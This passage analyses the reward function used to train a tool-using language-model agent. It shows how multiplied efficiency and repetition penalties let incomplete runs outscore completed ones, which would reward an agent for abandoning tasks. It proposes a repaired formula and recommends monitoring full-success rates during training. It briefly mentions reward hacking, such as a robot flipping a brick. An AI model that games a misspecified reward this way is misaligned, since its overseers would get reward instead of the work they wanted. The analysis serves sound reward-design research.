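Efficiency is 1 for up to 12 turns, then falls by 0.02 per turn to a minimum of 0.3. The repetition factor is normally 1, but it drops to 0.5 when the agent makes the same call three times and to 0 at four or more.

A completed task can earn less than an incomplete one, even though partial credit can't exceed 0.3 and a completed task can earn 1, because the two penalties multiply. A completed run of 47 turns has an efficiency of 0.3, and three identical calls halve its reward to 0.15. An incomplete run that matches eight of ten actions without repeating itself earns 0.24. A completed run with three identical calls earns less than that from 39 turns onwards.

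This inversion probably can't occur in training, because Chen and colleagues stop each episode after 25 steps. If a step is the same as a turn, efficiency never falls below 0.74, and a completed run with three identical calls earns at least 0.37. Reusing the same reward formula with a longer limit would bring the inversion back.

A different inversion remains within the limit. A completed run with four identical calls earns 0, however short it is, which is less than the incomplete run's 0.24. This inversion can also reward giving up partway through a task. For example, an agent may have matched eight of ten actions and need to make the same call a fourth time to finish. It earns 0.12 if it gives up, but 0 if it makes the call and completes the task.

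Tool failures make such a situation more likely. In the training environment, a call to a working tool returns an explicit error 26% of the time, so about 7% of calls would fail and then fail again when retried. The agent is then right to try a third time, but doing so halves its reward. Checking the same record again later would reduce the reward to 0. The danger is smaller if only consecutive calls count toward the penalty, which the paper doesn't specify.

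The formula implies these inversions, but Chen and colleagues report no runs that show them. They also don't compare their reward with a different one, so it's impossible to tell whether the inversions affected the trained model. The model's completion rate on unseen tasks under tool failures did rise, from 20.1% to 26.4%. Its runs settled at an average of 10.7 turns during training, so most probably avoided the efficiency penalty.

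### A repair

The designer can give every completed task a floor above the highest partial credit:

reward for a completed task = 0.4 + 0.6 × efficiency × repetition.

This does the same job as a cap on partial credit, but from the other side. The table repeats the audit with both versions.

| Outcome | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Completed in 12 turns, no repetition | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Completed in 25 turns, no repetition | 0.74 | 0.84 |
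| Completed in 25 turns, one call made three times | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Completed, one call made four times | 0 | 0.40 |
| Eight of ten actions matched, no repetition | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Eight of ten actions matched, one call made three times | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Eight of ten actions matched, one call made four times | 0 | 0 |

Every completed task now earns more than any incomplete one. Repetition can still reduce a successful run's reward by up to 0.6, and an agent that makes the same call four times without finishing still earns nothing.

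Choices with uncertain outcomes need checking too. Suppose the agent that has already made the same call three times could make a fourth, which would complete the task with probability q and otherwise achieve nothing. Under the original reward, giving up is better at any q, but under the repaired one, the fourth call is better when q × 0.4 exceeds 0.12, which means q is above 30%. A designer who wants the agent to try at lower odds can raise the floor.

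Another fix would be to leave failed calls out of the repetition count, since the agent isn't to blame for them. But some tools in this environment stay blocked for the whole episode, so an agent could call one over and over without a penalty.

### Outcomes nobody listed

An audit covers only the outcomes on the list. The designers of the brick-stacking reward could have ranked reaching, grasping and stacking correctly without thinking of a robot that flips the brick over. Muslimani and colleagues warn that a narrow set of examples can miss faults elsewhere. They collected theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards, because such agents behave in more varied ways than a designer is likely to imagine. In the food-and-water task, coefficients from 12 examples agreed closely with those from 1,200, but a language model's possible outputs vary far more than an agent's moves on a four-by-four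 grid.

When an odd behaviour appears in training, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the return of the run that contains it with the return of the same run, changed as little as possible to remove the behaviour. If the first return is higher, the reward is encouraging the behaviour, and the designer can add the two runs to the list as a new pair.

### Watching full success during training

The list can't be used to find inversions that arise in training, because in those cases the reward ranks the outcomes correctly, as the pass rate does for the three date programs. Harm-aware accuracy can indicate a risk of these inversions, but it only weakly predicts how training turns out.

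The designer therefore has to record the rate of full success separately from the total reward during training. In his slides, Knox recommends plotting the true return and the shaped return as two curves. This seems uncommon. Of the eight driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined in detail and judged to use shaping, none stated which part of its reward was the true one.

Chen and colleagues' training schedule shows why the separate record matters. It moves from easy episodes to harder ones in five phases, and the first phase ends once the average reward stays above 0.25 for three rounds. A model that completes 10% of its tasks at full reward, and matches 60% of the required actions in the rest, averages 0.26 and advances to the second phase. A model that completes 24% of its tasks, but matches none of the required actions in the rest, averages 0.24 and stays in the first phase. The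 next two phases also require a pass rate above 25%, which the first model would not meet.
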